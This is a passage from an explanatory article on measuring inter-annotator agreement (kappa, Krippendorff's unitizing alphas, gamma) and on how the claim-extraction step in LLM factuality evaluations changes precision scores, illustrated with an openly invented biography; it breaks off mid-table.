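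Hayes and Krippendorff object that this rewards coders for having different habits. For the 100 claims, kappa is 0.31 when the 15 disagreements are split eight and seven. When one coder is stricter in all 15, kappa rises to 0.35, although the coders' precision scores are now 15 points apart. Kappa rises because the coders' different habits lower the agreement expected by chance, while the raw agreement stays the same. The effect is small here, but anyone who wants coders to be interchangeable would want kappa to fall.

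Hayes and Krippendorff also recommend alpha, which Krippendorff developed, because it allows any number of coders, missing labels and ordered scales. With two coders and no missing labels, the choice of coefficient usually matters less than whether to correct for chance. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, advise against relying on raw agreement alone.

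### How much agreement is enough?

An alpha of 0.32 would fail most published standards, but not all. In 1977 Landis and Koch proposed names for ranges of kappa, and called values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair". A scale that Banerjee and colleagues published in 1999 treats everything below 0.40 as poor. Krippendorff has set a stricter standard for alpha:

- At 0.8 or above, he considered data reliable, though he later called this the absolute minimum and preferred 0.9.
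- Between 0.667 and 0.8, he accepted only tentative conclusions.
- Below 0.667, he considered the labels unreliable.

Klie and colleagues, who collected these scales, say the boundaries are arbitrary and have no theoretical foundation. Landis and Koch, for example, had only two-label tasks in mind. Defenders of the higher thresholds appeal to experience. Artstein and Poesio, who wrote a standard survey of agreement in computational linguistics, reported that datasets with lower values tended to be unreliable. That is some reason to be wary of a low value, but it doesn't establish whether 0.78 is good enough for a particular purpose. Klie and colleagues ask researchers to state the threshold they used, justify it, and compare their result with similar projects.

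The number of units matters too, because an alpha from a small sample is only an estimate. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five coders read 40 newspaper articles about an election and rated the challenger on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Not every coder rated every article, and alpha was 0.76. To estimate how far that might be from the true value, Hayes and Krippendorff used bootstrapping, drawing 10,000 random samples of the paired judgments and recalculating alpha for each. The 95% interval ran from 0.71 to 0.81. The estimated risk that the true alpha was below 0.70 was about 1%, and the risk that it was below 0.80 was about 95%. Both thresholds are conventional, so whether to accept these data depends almost entirely on which one a researcher adopts.

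Alpha also depends on whether researchers treat the labels as ordered. The 0.76 comes from a version that treats the four ratings as an ordered scale, so confusing neighbouring ratings lowers alpha only slightly. When Hayes and Krippendorff treated the same ratings as four unrelated categories, alpha fell to 0.48. Researchers would face the same choice with a verifier that labels claims "true", "unsure" or "false", and a published alpha means little unless they say which version they used.

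### Counting units: Guetzkow's U

None of these measures applies until the coders have the same units. In 1950 the psychologist Harold Guetzkow proposed a check on that earlier step. If the coders find n₁ and n₂ units in the same text, his index is the difference between the counts divided by their sum:

U = |n₁ − n₂|/(n₁ + n₂)

U measures disagreement, so lower is better, unlike with alpha. If one coder finds 20 units and the other 30, U = 10/50 = 0.20. If both find 25, U = 0.

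U is easy to calculate from two totals, which makes it useful as a warning. A high value shows that the coders can't have found the same units, but they can also disagree when the value is low. In the table of Vornholt units, each coder has three, so U = 0 even though the coders differed on every boundary decision where they could have. In *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, Krippendorff (2014) also objects that equal totals don't show what the coders counted. Comparing the average number of claims that two extractors find has the same limitation.

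### Measuring agreement on a continuous text

A better measure has to account for where the units are, and Krippendorff published a version of alpha that does this in 1995. It treats a text as a line, or continuum, on which each coder marks some stretches as units and leaves the rest as gaps. A researcher can measure the stretches in characters, words or seconds.

Anyone comparing published values has to know which version of the calculation produced them, because it has changed several times. Krippendorff thought the complexity of the original had discouraged people from using it, so he simplified it for the 2013 edition of his textbook. Three researchers at the University of Caen then tested the simpler version on artificial data and found that it failed to respond to some disagreements. He withdrew it and published replacements in 2014. In 2016, he and the Caen researchers revised the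 definition again because it behaved unexpectedly with more than two coders, and they added confidence intervals.

One of the 2014 coefficients, written Uα (and unrelated to Guetzkow's U), keeps each unit whole. The steps are as follows.

1. **Overlaps.** Compare each unit with every unit of the other coder that it overlaps. The difference between two units is the length that belongs to only one of them. If their labels differ, add the length they share.
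2. **Gaps.** If a unit lies entirely inside the other coder's gap, count twice its length. Ignore stretches that both coders left unmarked.
3. **Observed disagreement.** Add up these differences and divide by the number of comparisons.
4. **Expected disagreement.** Forget where the units were and who marked them, and pair each unit with every other one. For units of lengths a and b, the average difference over all the positions in which they could meet is (a² + b² + abδ)/(a + b), where δ is 0 if their labels match and 1 if they don't. To combine the pairs, divide the sum of all the numerators by the sum of all the denominators.

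As before, alpha is 1 minus observed over expected disagreement.

### Two coders and 28 words

Here are the last three sentences of the Vornholt biography, as two coders might mark them. Coder A finds three claims. Coder B leaves the date out of the first claim, wrongly accepts the reason for the medal, and overlooks the year of death.

| Words | Text | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | In 1958 | First claim, supported | Gap |
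| 3–9 | she designed the flood barrier at Tarnsund, | First claim, supported | First claim, supported |
| 10–16 | and it won her the Halder Medal. | Second claim, unsupported | Second claim, supported |
| 17–24 | Her work was a lighthouse for younger engineers. | Gap | Gap |
| 25–28 | She died in 1994. | Third claim, supported | Gap |

The coders differ on three claims. Their claims about the barrier differ by the two words "In 1958", which adds 2. Their claims about the medal cover the same seven words but have different labels, which adds 7. The claim about her death has no counterpart, so its four words count double and add 8. Both coders skipped the lighthouse, which adds nothing. The observed disagreement is (2 + 7 + 8)/3 = 5.67.

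The expected disagreement comes from all five units, which are 9, 7 and 4 words long for Coder A and 7 and 7 words long for Coder B. These units form ten pairs, whose numerators sum to 1,165 and whose denominators sum to 136, so the expected disagreement is 1,165/136 = 8.57. Alpha is therefore 1 − 5.67/8.57 = 0.34.

That number is low, but it doesn't show on its own whether the coders struggled to find the claims or to label them. Separating the two requires additional coefficients.

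### What the four related coefficients isolate

The four measures in the 2016 family all calculate agreement from lengths of text, not from whole units. In the Vornholt example, this means checking whether both coders gave each word the same status: supported, unsupported or gap.

The broadest coefficient, uα, measures agreement on units and labels together. The coders treat 13 of the 28 words differently, so observed disagreement is 0.46. Expected disagreement is 0.65, calculated from the total lengths of supported text, unsupported text and gaps, with a correction so that no unit is paired with itself. uα is therefore 1 − 0.46/0.65, or 0.29.

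A second coefficient, |uα, ignores the labels and measures only how well coders agree on which text contains claims and which is gap. The coders differ on six words, "In 1958" and "She died in 1994". Observed disagreement is 0.21 and expected disagreement is 0.52, so |uα is 0.59.

The coefficient for labels, cuα, uses only the text that both coders marked, which here is two stretches of seven words. The coders agree on the label for one and disagree on the other. Since three of the four labels are "supported", random labelling would do equally well, so cuα is 0. Two stretches are far too few for a real test, but the contrast with 0.59 shows why it is useful to measure agreement on labels separately. These coders need better instructions for checking evidence more urgently than for finding claims.

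The remaining coefficient, kα, measures agreement on one label at a time. In a large sample of claims, it could show that coders agree well on "supported" but badly on "unsupported", or the reverse.

Krippendorff gives an example of the opposite pattern, in which two coders mark nine units on a line of length 76. The coefficient for separating units from gaps is 0.34 and the one for labels, cuα, is 0.46, so these coders had more trouble deciding what to mark than how to label it. The label coefficient is calculated from a length of only 30, because the coders marked little of the same text. Klie and colleagues call cuα the most applicable of the four coefficients. Using it alone for a pipeline would be risky, because a claim that one coder misses entirely drops out of the calculation.

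All four can also miss differences in how coders split a passage into units. Suppose one coder marks a 20-word passage as a single supported claim, and the other divides it into two supported claims of ten words each. Every word has the same label, so if both coders leave the rest of the text unmarked, uα is 1, whereas Uα, which compares whole units, is 0.33. In claim decomposition, the two versions would add one and two claims, respectively, to the denominator of factual precision, so anyone studying how finely extractors split sentences needs a measure that registers the split.

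Mathet (2016) explains in *Krippendorff's Alpha-reliabilities for Unitizing a Continuum*, the manual for the free software that calculates these coefficients, that units marked by one coder must also not overlap. This restriction affects most claim lists because claims often overlap. The four claims in the opening sentence of the biography, for example, all use Vornholt's name. Decontextualization also adds words that appeared elsewhere in the response or not at all. To use the alphas, a researcher would have to trace each claim back to a separate stretch of the response, and there may be no sensible way to do that for the biography's opening sentence.

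### Gamma: match the units, then compare them

In 2015, Yann Mathet, Antoine Widlöcher and Jean-Philippe Métivier developed gamma, an alternative to the alphas. It first matches one coder's units with the other's. In *The Agreement Measure γcat a Complement to γ Focused on Categorization*, Mathet (2017) explains the procedure and adds two coefficients for labels.

Gamma begins with a dissimilarity for every possible pair of units, which combines how far apart their boundaries are with how different their labels are. Software then looks for the best overall alignment, in which each group contains at most one unit from each coder. A unit with no plausible partner goes with an empty one, at a cost. The average dissimilarity of the aligned units gives the observed disorder, δ. To find the expected disorder, δₑ, the software shuffles the coders' units at random many times and repeats the whole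 calculation. The result has the same form as alpha:

γ = 1 − δ/δₑ

For the 28 words about Vornholt, a sensible alignment would pair the two claims about the barrier, pair the two about the medal, and leave the claim about her death unpaired.

Mathet argues that matching whole units avoids false disagreements about labels. In one of his examples, two coders each mark three units with the same three labels in the same order, but place the boundaries slightly differently. The edge of one coder's unit overlaps the other coder's neighbouring unit, which has a different label. A method based on overlaps therefore records about 20% disagreement on labels, though the coders would say they had labelled everything alike. Matching whole units compares each unit with its counterpart, so the label disagreement disappears.

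The measures also differ in how much weight they give long units. Mathet imagines two coders marking names in a text about Barack Obama. They agree on the label for "Barack Hussein Obama II" and disagree on the label for "Obama". Their agreement is 50% counted by unit (one of two) and 80% counted by word (four of five). Factual precision counts a three-word claim and a 30-word claim equally, so gamma, which counts by unit, is closer to what a pipeline does.

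Gamma also allows overlapping and nested units, which removes one obstacle to using it for claims. It still needs each unit to have a position in the text, so a rewritten claim has to be traced back to its source here too. When one coder keeps a sentence whole and another divides it in two, gamma can pair only one half with the whole sentence, and it counts the other half as an extra unit. That penalty is arguably fair, but the gamma score alone doesn't distinguish a split from a unit that the other coder missed.

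For that reason, Mathet offers separate coefficients for labels. γcat measures agreement on the labels of aligned units, and γk does the same for a single label. γcat excludes missed units by design. If one coder finds 100 units, and the other finds only 50 of them but labels those 50 identically, γcat is 1. This is correct as a measure of label agreement, but reporting it without the overall gamma would hide the fact that one coder missed half the units.

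### Good agreement under every scheme

Raters can agree closely under several ways of dividing the same material. In *How unitizing affects annotation of cohesion*, Ceccaldi, Lehmann-Willenbrock and colleagues (2019) divided 12 videos of small groups playing a bargaining game, each a little under a minute long, in five ways. Three schemes used fixed windows of 8, 15 or 21 seconds. The fourth started a new unit when the speaker or the argument changed, and the fifth followed a theory of how people perceive the boundaries of events. The schemes produced between 30 and 73 units. Ninety-nine volunteers then rated how cohesive the group looked in each clip, both socially and in working on the task.

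Agreement was excellent under every scheme, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement for numerical ratings) between 0.94 and 0.98. These figures describe the average of several raters, which is more reliable than a single rater's score. With about seven usable ratings per clip, the standard conversion puts the reliability of a single rater at roughly 0.7 to 0.9, which is still respectable.

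So raters could apply the questionnaire consistently to very different kinds of clips. The result doesn't show whether people would agree on where to cut, because every rater using a given scheme saw the same clips. The fixed windows needed no judgment, and a trained psychologist made the event-based cuts. In a claim decomposition pipeline, this is like testing several verifiers on claims from one extractor at a time.

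High agreement also did not make the schemes interchangeable. The researchers compared the scores with those of an expert who had watched each recording whole. For social cohesion, the average squared error was 25.4 with units based on changes of speaker and 6.9 with 21-second windows. For task cohesion, the schemes showed no significant difference in error, though with only 12 recordings the study could easily have missed one. The amount of variation in the scores also depended on the scheme. The speaker-based units had excellent reliability, yet their social cohesion scores were the furthest from the expert's. A team that had tried only those units could not have detected this error from its reliability figure.

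### What to do when the units are unclear

The most common advice for text with no natural units is to set the units before anyone assigns labels. Campbell and colleagues standardized the passages in their interviews so that both coders coded the same text. They could then trace disagreements about labels to the codes, which they revised after each trial. They tried the scheme on 11 transcripts, one at a time, and ended with 60 codes. Since nobody could keep that many in mind at once, each coder went through each transcript twice, using half the codes each time.

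Kurasaki (2000) warned in *Intercoder Reliability for Validating Conclusions Drawn from Open-Ended Interview Data* that cutting passages out in advance can change their meaning by removing context. Kurasaki instead let coders choose their own segments in interviews with 20 third-generation Japanese Americans. Reliability was above 0.80 for 15 of 17 themes, and the coders also segmented the text consistently. This shows that predefined units aren't always necessary, though coders probably agree more easily on broad themes in an interview than on exactly where a factual claim begins and ends. Krippendorff also has doubts about units chosen because they are easy to count, such as pages or 30-second intervals, since they can separate a question from its answer.

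Training helps coders agree on both units and labels. Klie and colleagues cite an analysis of many earlier studies that found agreement rose with the intensity of training. They recommend training experts too, since experts may know the subject but not the project's rules. They also recommend running a pilot study on the hardest examples available and then revising the instructions. If only the project's leaders run the pilot, though, agreement may depend on unwritten knowledge that later coders won't have.

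Agreement reached through discussion calls for similar caution. Campbell and colleagues distinguish reliability, which is agreement between coders working alone, from negotiated agreement, which is measured after they discuss their differences. Their coding scheme reached moderate reliability and high negotiated agreement. Discussion can correct mistakes, especially when one coder knows the subject better, as the lead researcher did in this project. But high negotiated agreement doesn't show that a new pair of coders would have reached the same labels, because one coder may have persuaded the other.

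Separate coefficients exist for units and labels, which is a good reason to publish both results. A team could first have coders divide the same texts independently and report agreement on the units. It could then give them one agreed list of units and report agreement on the labels. The second test doesn't measure disagreement about boundaries, so it can't replace the first. Klie and colleagues add that agreement for each label and each pair of coders can reveal a confusing category or a careless coder that a single average would hide.

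Many projects skip these steps, or at least don't report them. Klie and colleagues examined 314 papers that introduced text datasets with some human annotation or checking. About half calculated agreement between annotators, 22% mentioned a pilot study, and 18% mentioned training.

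## Do extractors agree on what the claims are?

Researchers can test how an extractor divides a text much as they test human coders. They can run one extractor twice on a response, run two different extractors on it, or compare an extractor's list with one that people have written or corrected. Much of the published evidence comes from side checks in papers on other topics.

### One extractor, run twice

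When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore a second time, it returned identical lists for fewer than half of the responses. The disagreement may be smaller than this suggests, because a single changed claim is enough to make two lists differ. Suppose each claim has a 97% chance of coming out the same in a second run, independently of the others. A list of 28 claims, roughly the average for the untrained model in that study, would then have only a 43% chance of coming out identical (0.97²⁸ ≈ 0.43).

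A list with one altered claim and a list with ten both count as failures, so the finding doesn't show whether the extractor repeats nearly every claim or is much less stable. Longer responses usually contain more claims that could change, so they fail more often even if the extractor is equally stable on each claim.

Measuring the overlap between lists is more informative. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated an extraction three times on the same reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working through a problem. It reports the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of claims two lists share divided by the number of distinct claims across both. The average was 0.89 for Kimi-K2 Thinking and 0.79 for DeepSeek V3.2. With 25 claims per run, an overlap of 0.79 means two lists share about 22 claims, and each has about three that the other lacks.

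A model can extract different lists from the same text even with its deliberate randomness turned off. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a language model extracted the legal issues from 50 court judgments twice, using the same prompts, the same random seed and a temperature of zero, which should make a model always choose the most likely next word. The two runs had 63 issues in common, and about 35 appeared in only one of them. That is a Jaccard overlap of 0.64, or an F1 (twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the lists) of 78.3%. Two human experts reached an F1 of 88.1%.

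The gap was wider for the citations attached to the shared issues, where agreement was 73.2% for the two runs and 97.1% for the experts. Some of the gap would disappear in normal use, because the system later filters out citations that don't occur in the judgment. Legal issues are broader than factual claims and leave more room for interpretation, so these figures are weak evidence of how stable VeriScore is.

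### Why coefficients for text spans don't transfer directly

Krippendorff's alphas for unitizing and Mathet's gamma depend on where units lie in a text, so rewritten claims are a problem for both, and overlapping claims are also a problem for the alphas. A claim may also draw on several sentences. If a response says that Vornholt moved to Hamburg in 1940, and two sentences later that she began her thesis that same year, the claim that she began it in 1940 depends on both sentences. Wan and colleagues argue that extractors working one sentence at a time tend to miss such claims.

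One way to adapt the older methods is to map each claim back to its source in the response. This is easy at the sentence level if the extractor processes one sentence at a time. *ElementCheck* compared three systems only on the same 2,468 source sentences, so that differences in which sentences they covered wouldn't affect the result. But two extractors can still extract different claims from the same sentence.

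Extractors can also be compared more finely, by the pieces of information they capture from each sentence. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), who developed an extractor called Claimify, had a language model divide each sentence once into these pieces, or "elements", and then checked which elements each extractor's claims covered. One of their example sentences is "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes." An extractor that returns "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" finds claims in the sentence but omits both numbers.

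Because every extractor is checked against the same elements, rewriting and overlap no longer make their claims hard to compare. A researcher could label each element "covered" or "not covered" for each extractor and calculate an ordinary alpha. But that alpha would depend on how one model divided the sentences into elements, and it wouldn't reflect whether an extractor combined two elements into one claim or kept them separate.

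The other adaptation compares claims by meaning instead of position. Two claims match if each entails the other, so that neither could be true while the other was false. Entailment in one direction isn't enough, because "born in Kiel in 1921" entails "born in Kiel" but also includes the year. Each claim can have at most one partner, as in gamma.

Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) use a related procedure in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*. Their software turns each claim into a vector that represents its meaning, measures the similarity of every pair across two lists, and finds the best one-to-one assignment. It then discards pairs below a similarity threshold and calculates the Jaccard overlap. They tuned the threshold to reproduce manual matches as closely as possible. The method can still match claims that contradict each other, because sentences like "born in 1921" and "born in 1923" are very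 similar. A test of mutual entailment should reject such matches.

### Matching two short lists

The lists in the following comparison are invented for illustration. Suppose an extractor processes these two sentences from the Vornholt biography twice: "Edda Vornholt was a German hydrologist born in Kiel in 1921" and "In 1958 she designed the flood barrier at Tarnsund, and it won her the Halder Medal."

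| Run A | Run B |
|---|---|
| A1. Edda Vornholt was German. | B1. Edda Vornholt was a German hydrologist. |
| A2. Edda Vornholt was a hydrologist. | B2. Edda Vornholt was born in Kiel. |
| A3. Edda Vornholt was born in Kiel in 1921. | B3. Edda Vornholt was born in 1921. |
| A4. Edda Vornholt designed the Tarnsund flood barrier in 1958. | B4. In 1958, Edda Vornholt designed the flood barrier at Tarnsund. |
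| A5. The Tarnsund barrier won Edda Vornholt the Halder Medal. | B5. Edda Vornholt won the Halder Medal. |

No claim has the same wording in both lists, so exact matching finds no agreement. Guetzkow's U compares only the number of claims, and both lists have five, so U is 0, which suggests perfect agreement.

Under mutual entailment, only A4 and B4 match. B1 entails A1 and A2, but neither of them alone entails B1. Similarly, A3 entails B2 and B3, but neither of them alone entails A3. A5 entails B5, but B5 doesn't entail A5 because it doesn't mention the barrier. With one match, F1 is (2 × 1)/(5 + 5) = 0.20, and the Jaccard overlap is 1/9 = 0.11.

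Those low values reflect differences both in content and in how the runs divide it into claims. To separate the two, we can check whether each claim follows from the *whole* of the other list. All five claims in Run B follow from Run A, and all but A5 of the five in Run A follow from Run B. So the runs agree on nearly all the content and differ mainly in how they divide it. Run B omits only the reason for the medal. The encyclopedia contradicts the biography on that point, so a verifier should reject A5 and accept B5.

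Both results seem worth reporting, because matched pairs measure agreement on units and entailed shares measure agreement on content. Correcting for chance matters less than it does for labels, because two lists extracted from biographies of different people would share hardly any mutually entailing claims.

The entailment test has its own errors. Metropolitansky and Larson compared automated judgments with their own on whether each of 80 claims followed from its source sentence and context. The judgments of an off-the-shelf entailment model differed from theirs on 32 claims in one configuration and 12 in another, while those of a prompted GPT-4o differed on five. Comparing every pair of claims also takes many tests. Two lists of 25 claims form 625 pairs, and checking mutual entailment takes two tests per pair.

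### Different extractors, same text

Different extractors can find similar numbers of claims in one kind of text and very different numbers in another. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compares three extractors run with the same underlying model. VeriScore writes claims as sentences, RefChecker writes triples of subject, relation and object, and the paper's own extractor, TriQua, writes triples to which it can attach qualifiers such as a date. From 157 biographies, VeriScore extracted 3,567 claims, RefChecker 3,253 and TriQua 3,565. From 200 answers from LongFact, which covers more abstract topics, they extracted 10,686, 5,198 and 10,032 respectively.

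VeriScore and TriQua differ by only two claims across all the biographies, but the units they extract may still differ. Liu and colleagues use the example of a sentence stating that France had a population of 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. VeriScore keeps it as one claim. TriQua also counts it as one fact, but attaches the date and the exclusion as separate qualifiers that a verifier can reject individually. RefChecker splits it into three triples. Since RefChecker splits this sentence more finely but returns only half as many claims on LongFact, it probably omits much of the content there.

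Metropolitansky and Larson found a wider spread on Microsoft Copilot's answers to a broad range of questions. They ran four extractors with GPT-4o, so the differences come from the prompts and procedures, not the model. DnD splits and decontextualizes sentences in a single prompt. The last two columns compare the extractors with human judgments about which sentences contain a factual claim.

| Extractor | Claims tested for entailment | Claims the source entails | Sentences with a claim from which it extracted something | Sentences without a claim that it skipped |
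|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 93.9% | 88.3% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 99.5% | 6.5% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 99.6% | 2.7% |

DnD's list is 3.7 times as long as VeriScore's. Some of the difference comes from how finely the extractors split a sentence, but they also differ in which sentences they split. SAFE and DnD have no instructions for a sentence without a factual claim, and they extract something from almost every one. VeriScore extracts too little, returning nothing for about a third of the sentences in which people saw a claim.

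Schmidt and colleagues wrote detailed guidelines for extracting facts from German administrative documents. Two people applied them independently to three documents, and seven language models applied a version of them to 800. Agreement on how to split the text was "highly variable" between two people, between a person and a model, and between two models.

The annotators disagreed most about how finely to split conditions and lists, and whether to repeat a condition in every fact that depends on it. Even "The dog was brown and very tall" could be one fact or two. Three documents are too few to show how well people agree in general, but the disagreement persisted after several revisions of the guidelines.

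### Does this sentence contain a claim at all?

The human judgments in the table above come from three annotators who labelled 6,490 sentences from 396 Copilot answers. Their guidelines define a verifiable claim as one specific enough for a fact-checker to know what evidence to look for. Opinions, advice, speculation and general introductions don't count. A sentence counts if any part of it is checkable. For example, "The partnership between Company X and Company Y illustrates the power of innovation" counts because someone could check whether the partnership exists.

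In a first practice round on nine answers, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.44. The annotators discussed their disagreements and labelled nine more answers, and alpha rose to 0.54. In the final round, two people independently labelled each of the remaining 378 answers, and alpha reached 0.72. Krippendorff would accept only tentative conclusions at that level. Since about 63% of sentences contained a claim, an alpha of 0.72 means the annotators disagreed on roughly 13% of sentences.

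Agreement was higher, at 0.86, on the 82% of sentences where both annotators were confident. This helps show where the difficulty lies, but an extractor has to handle the other 18% too. All three annotators belonged to the same research group and had practised together, so a new team with only the written guidelines might agree less.

Disagreement between human annotators limits what a comparison with people can show. Claimify's decision about whether a sentence contains a claim matched the final human label for 91.8% of sentences. Two trained annotators disagreed with each other more often than Claimify disagreed with the final labels, so some of its apparent errors are probably sentences on which reasonable people differ. One of the annotators also co-wrote the Claimify paper and settled the disagreements in the final round, so the reference labels may reflect the same view of checkability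 as Claimify's prompts.

Even an extractor designed to return only verifiable claims can produce items that aren't claims. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, two authors independently examined 300 items that VeriScore had extracted, and both judged that 24 of them weren't claims. VeriScore had extracted bare song titles, such as "One Moment More", from one singer's biography, and the verifier had labelled them supported. The 24 items make up 8% of the sample, but that rate may not hold for VeriScore's output overall, because the researchers chose the sample to balance supported with unsupported items and relevant with irrelevant ones.

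### Testing the quality of a list

Most tests of extractors compare a list with the response it came from, not with another list. Metropolitansky and Larson assess three properties:

- **Entailment.** If the response is true, every extracted claim must be true.
- **Coverage.** The claims should include all the verifiable information and leave out the rest.
- **Decontextualization.** A claim shouldn't lack context that would change the fact-checker's verdict.

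They test the last of these by writing a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, then searching for evidence and judging each version separately. For example, a sentence might report that John Smith supported government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles. The bare claim "John Smith supports government regulations" is clear on its own, but a search might turn up his opposition to regulation in healthcare and lead the verifier to reject it. With Google Search as the evidence source, the two versions received different verdicts for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and 13.0% of DnD's, with SAFE and VeriScore in between. Some of these differences may be noise, because each version gets its own search.

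*DecMetrics*, by Huang (2025), turns similar ideas into scores that can also serve as a training reward for an extractor. Completeness is the estimated probability that the claims together support the original text, and correctness is the share of claims that the original supports. A third score, semantic entropy, penalizes repetition. It puts two claims in the same group if *either* entails the other, and then calculates

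H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the share of claims in group C. Entailment in one direction is a sensible test here, because "born in Kiel" adds nothing to a list that already contains "born in Kiel in 1921". It would be too loose for deciding whether two extractors had found the same claim.

Semantic entropy also gives finer splitting a higher score. With natural logarithms, five claims that don't overlap score 1.61, and ten score 2.30. The model that makes the entailment judgments is another weak point. Huang trained it on synthetic data. It was 99.1% accurate on held-out data of the same kind but 72.0% accurate on MultiNLI, a standard entailment test on which four existing models scored between 81% and 94%.

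FactLens, a 2025 benchmark by Kushan Mitra and colleagues, measures some of the same things. According to Liu and colleagues, it scores atomicity (whether a claim contains a single piece of information), sufficiency, fabrication and redundancy, and compares the scores with human annotations. Metropolitansky and Larson leave out atomicity because there is no clear point to stop splitting. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into a claim about each state, but someone could then extract "California exists".

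A list of claims can score well on entailment and still be poor. Wan and colleagues examined the 57 claims that SAFE extracted from a single 19-sentence response and judged 39 of them (68%) faulty. They say older pipelines extract unverifiable claims, repeat claims, and omit claims they should include. Many unverifiable or repeated claims would pass an entailment test, because a tautology or a duplicate is still true if the response is. That helps explain how SAFE can have an entailment rate of 96.6% in one study and a failure rate of 68% in another, though the 68% comes from a single response, which is very little evidence.

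Wan and colleagues also compared the number of claims each pipeline extracted with the number in a human reference, across 400 questions and answers. The average gap was 3.4 claims for their own pipeline, FaStfact, 7.3 for VeriScore, 14.3 for SAFE, and 21.3 for a version of FActScore with web search. Annotators who checked FaStfact's lists left an average of 14.8 claims per response unchanged, revised 0.9, removed 1.2 and added 2.2. The removals and additions total 3.4, the same as FaStfact's gap, which suggests that these edited lists were the reference for all the pipelines. If so, the comparison favours FaStfact, because people who start from a list tend to keep most of its divisions between claims. The annotators would probably have kept many of SAFE's divisions if they had started from SAFE's lists.

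### How faithful claims can come from an unstable extractor

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* reports much better extraction results. Its audit covered 410 claims extracted from 15 responses on people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The auditors judged 99.8% of the claims faithful to the response and found only three claims missing.

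These results are compatible with the finding that VeriScore's lists often change between runs. The audit used a different extractor, but even the same one could produce both results, because many different lists can be faithful to the same response. The opening sentence about Vornholt contains four details, which an extractor can put in separate claims, combine into one, or group in any other way. All 15 possible groupings are faithful to the sentence and leave nothing out. If a second sentence also has four details, the two together have 15 × 15 = 225 possible lists, before counting differences in wording.

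An auditor who sees one of these lists can check whether its claims are faithful and complete, but not whether the extractor would group them the same way again. Lists with different groupings may all pass that check. Clearer instructions, such as requiring one detail per claim, could allow fewer groupings, though people would still have to agree on what counts as a detail.

Ambiguous sentences also cause variation. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B." This could mean that both companies made progress in both fields, or that each made progress in one. An extractor might follow one reading in one run and the other in the next, and an auditor could accept either. Claimify extracts nothing from a sentence if the context doesn't settle its meaning. This avoids an arbitrary choice between readings,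 but Claimify still uses a language model to classify whether the context settles the meaning, and the result could differ between runs.

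## How does the way a text is split change its score?

Two extractors can both represent a response faithfully and still lead to different scores, even if the verifier makes no mistakes. Factual precision weights every claim equally, so a sentence counts once for each claim extracted from it. If one sentence yields five claims and the next yields one, the first has five times the influence on the score, regardless of its importance.

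### A sentence weighs as much as its claims

Take the sentences of a response that yield at least one claim. Let n be the number of claims from a sentence and p the share of them that the evidence supports, so the sentence contributes np supported claims. Precision for the whole response is the sum of np divided by the sum of n, or equivalently

P = mean(np)/mean(n)

The covariance of n and p measures whether the two rise and fall together across sentences. It is defined as mean(np) − mean(n) × mean(p). Using this to replace mean(np) gives

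P = mean(p) + Cov(n, p)/mean(n)

The first term is the score the response would get if every sentence counted equally. The second term is positive when the extractor produces more claims per accurate sentence than per inaccurate one, and negative when it does the reverse. The second term is zero if every sentence yields the same number of claims.

In the Vornholt biography, the shares of supported claims in the four sentences that contain claims are 3/4, 1/2, 2/3 and 1, which average 0.73. Precision is slightly lower, at 0.70, because the one fully accurate sentence, about her death, yields a single claim.

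Splitting can also change p itself. Suppose a response has five sentences and its only error is the year in "In 1949 she joined the harbour board in Emden." The table shows five ways of splitting it.

| How the extractor splits the response | Supported claims | Precision | mean(p) | Cov(n, p)/mean(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One claim per sentence | 4 of 5 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Three per sentence, with the year in one claim | 14 of 15 | 93% | 93% | 0 |
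| Three per sentence, with the year in all three | 12 of 15 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Three per true sentence, one from the false sentence | 12 of 13 | 92% | 80% | +12 points |
| One per true sentence, three from the false sentence, with the year in all three | 4 of 7 | 57% | 80% | −23 points |

In the second row, the extractor separates the year from the board and the town, so two of the three claims are still true. In the third, each claim repeats the one before and adds a detail: "in 1949 she joined a board", "in 1949 she joined a harbour board", "in 1949 she joined the harbour board in Emden". All three are false because they all include the wrong year. The last two rows change only the weight of the false sentence in the score.

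Precision ranges from 57% to 93% across the rows, even though the text is identical and the verifier is always right. A reader who cares about individual details might prefer 93%, and one who wants to know how many sentences to trust might prefer 80%. Both figures fit the definition of precision equally well, because it doesn't specify how large a claim should be.

Splitting a passage into more claims gives it more weight within its response. If evaluators calculate precision for each response and then average the results, each response still counts equally. If they pool the claims from many responses, a response that yields 60 claims also counts three times as much as one that yields 20.

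Finer splitting raises F1@K even when precision stays the same. With K = 10, the first row of the table has an F1@K of 0.53. The third row has the same precision, but its 12 supported claims exceed K, so its F1@K is 0.89. Tripling K to 30 would lower it to 0.53. Anyone who changes the extractor therefore has to recalculate K.

### The same biographies, split six ways

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) tested how much the way a text is split changes its score. They ran several extractors on 6,000 biographies released by Min and colleagues, 500 from each of 12 language models, and kept the verifier and evidence source the same. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are now useful mainly for showing how much they changed between extractors.

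Five of the methods below prompt the same language model with different instructions and examples. PredPatt applies grammatical rules and uses the language model only to reword the results. The last column compares GPT-4 with Alpaca 65B, an older open model.

| Method | Claims per biography | Claims the source sentence supports | Average FActScore | GPT-4's lead over Alpaca 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
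| Prompt with Wanner and colleagues' hand-split examples | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0% | 7.1 points |
| Prompt to split "as much as possible" | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9% | 9.1 points |
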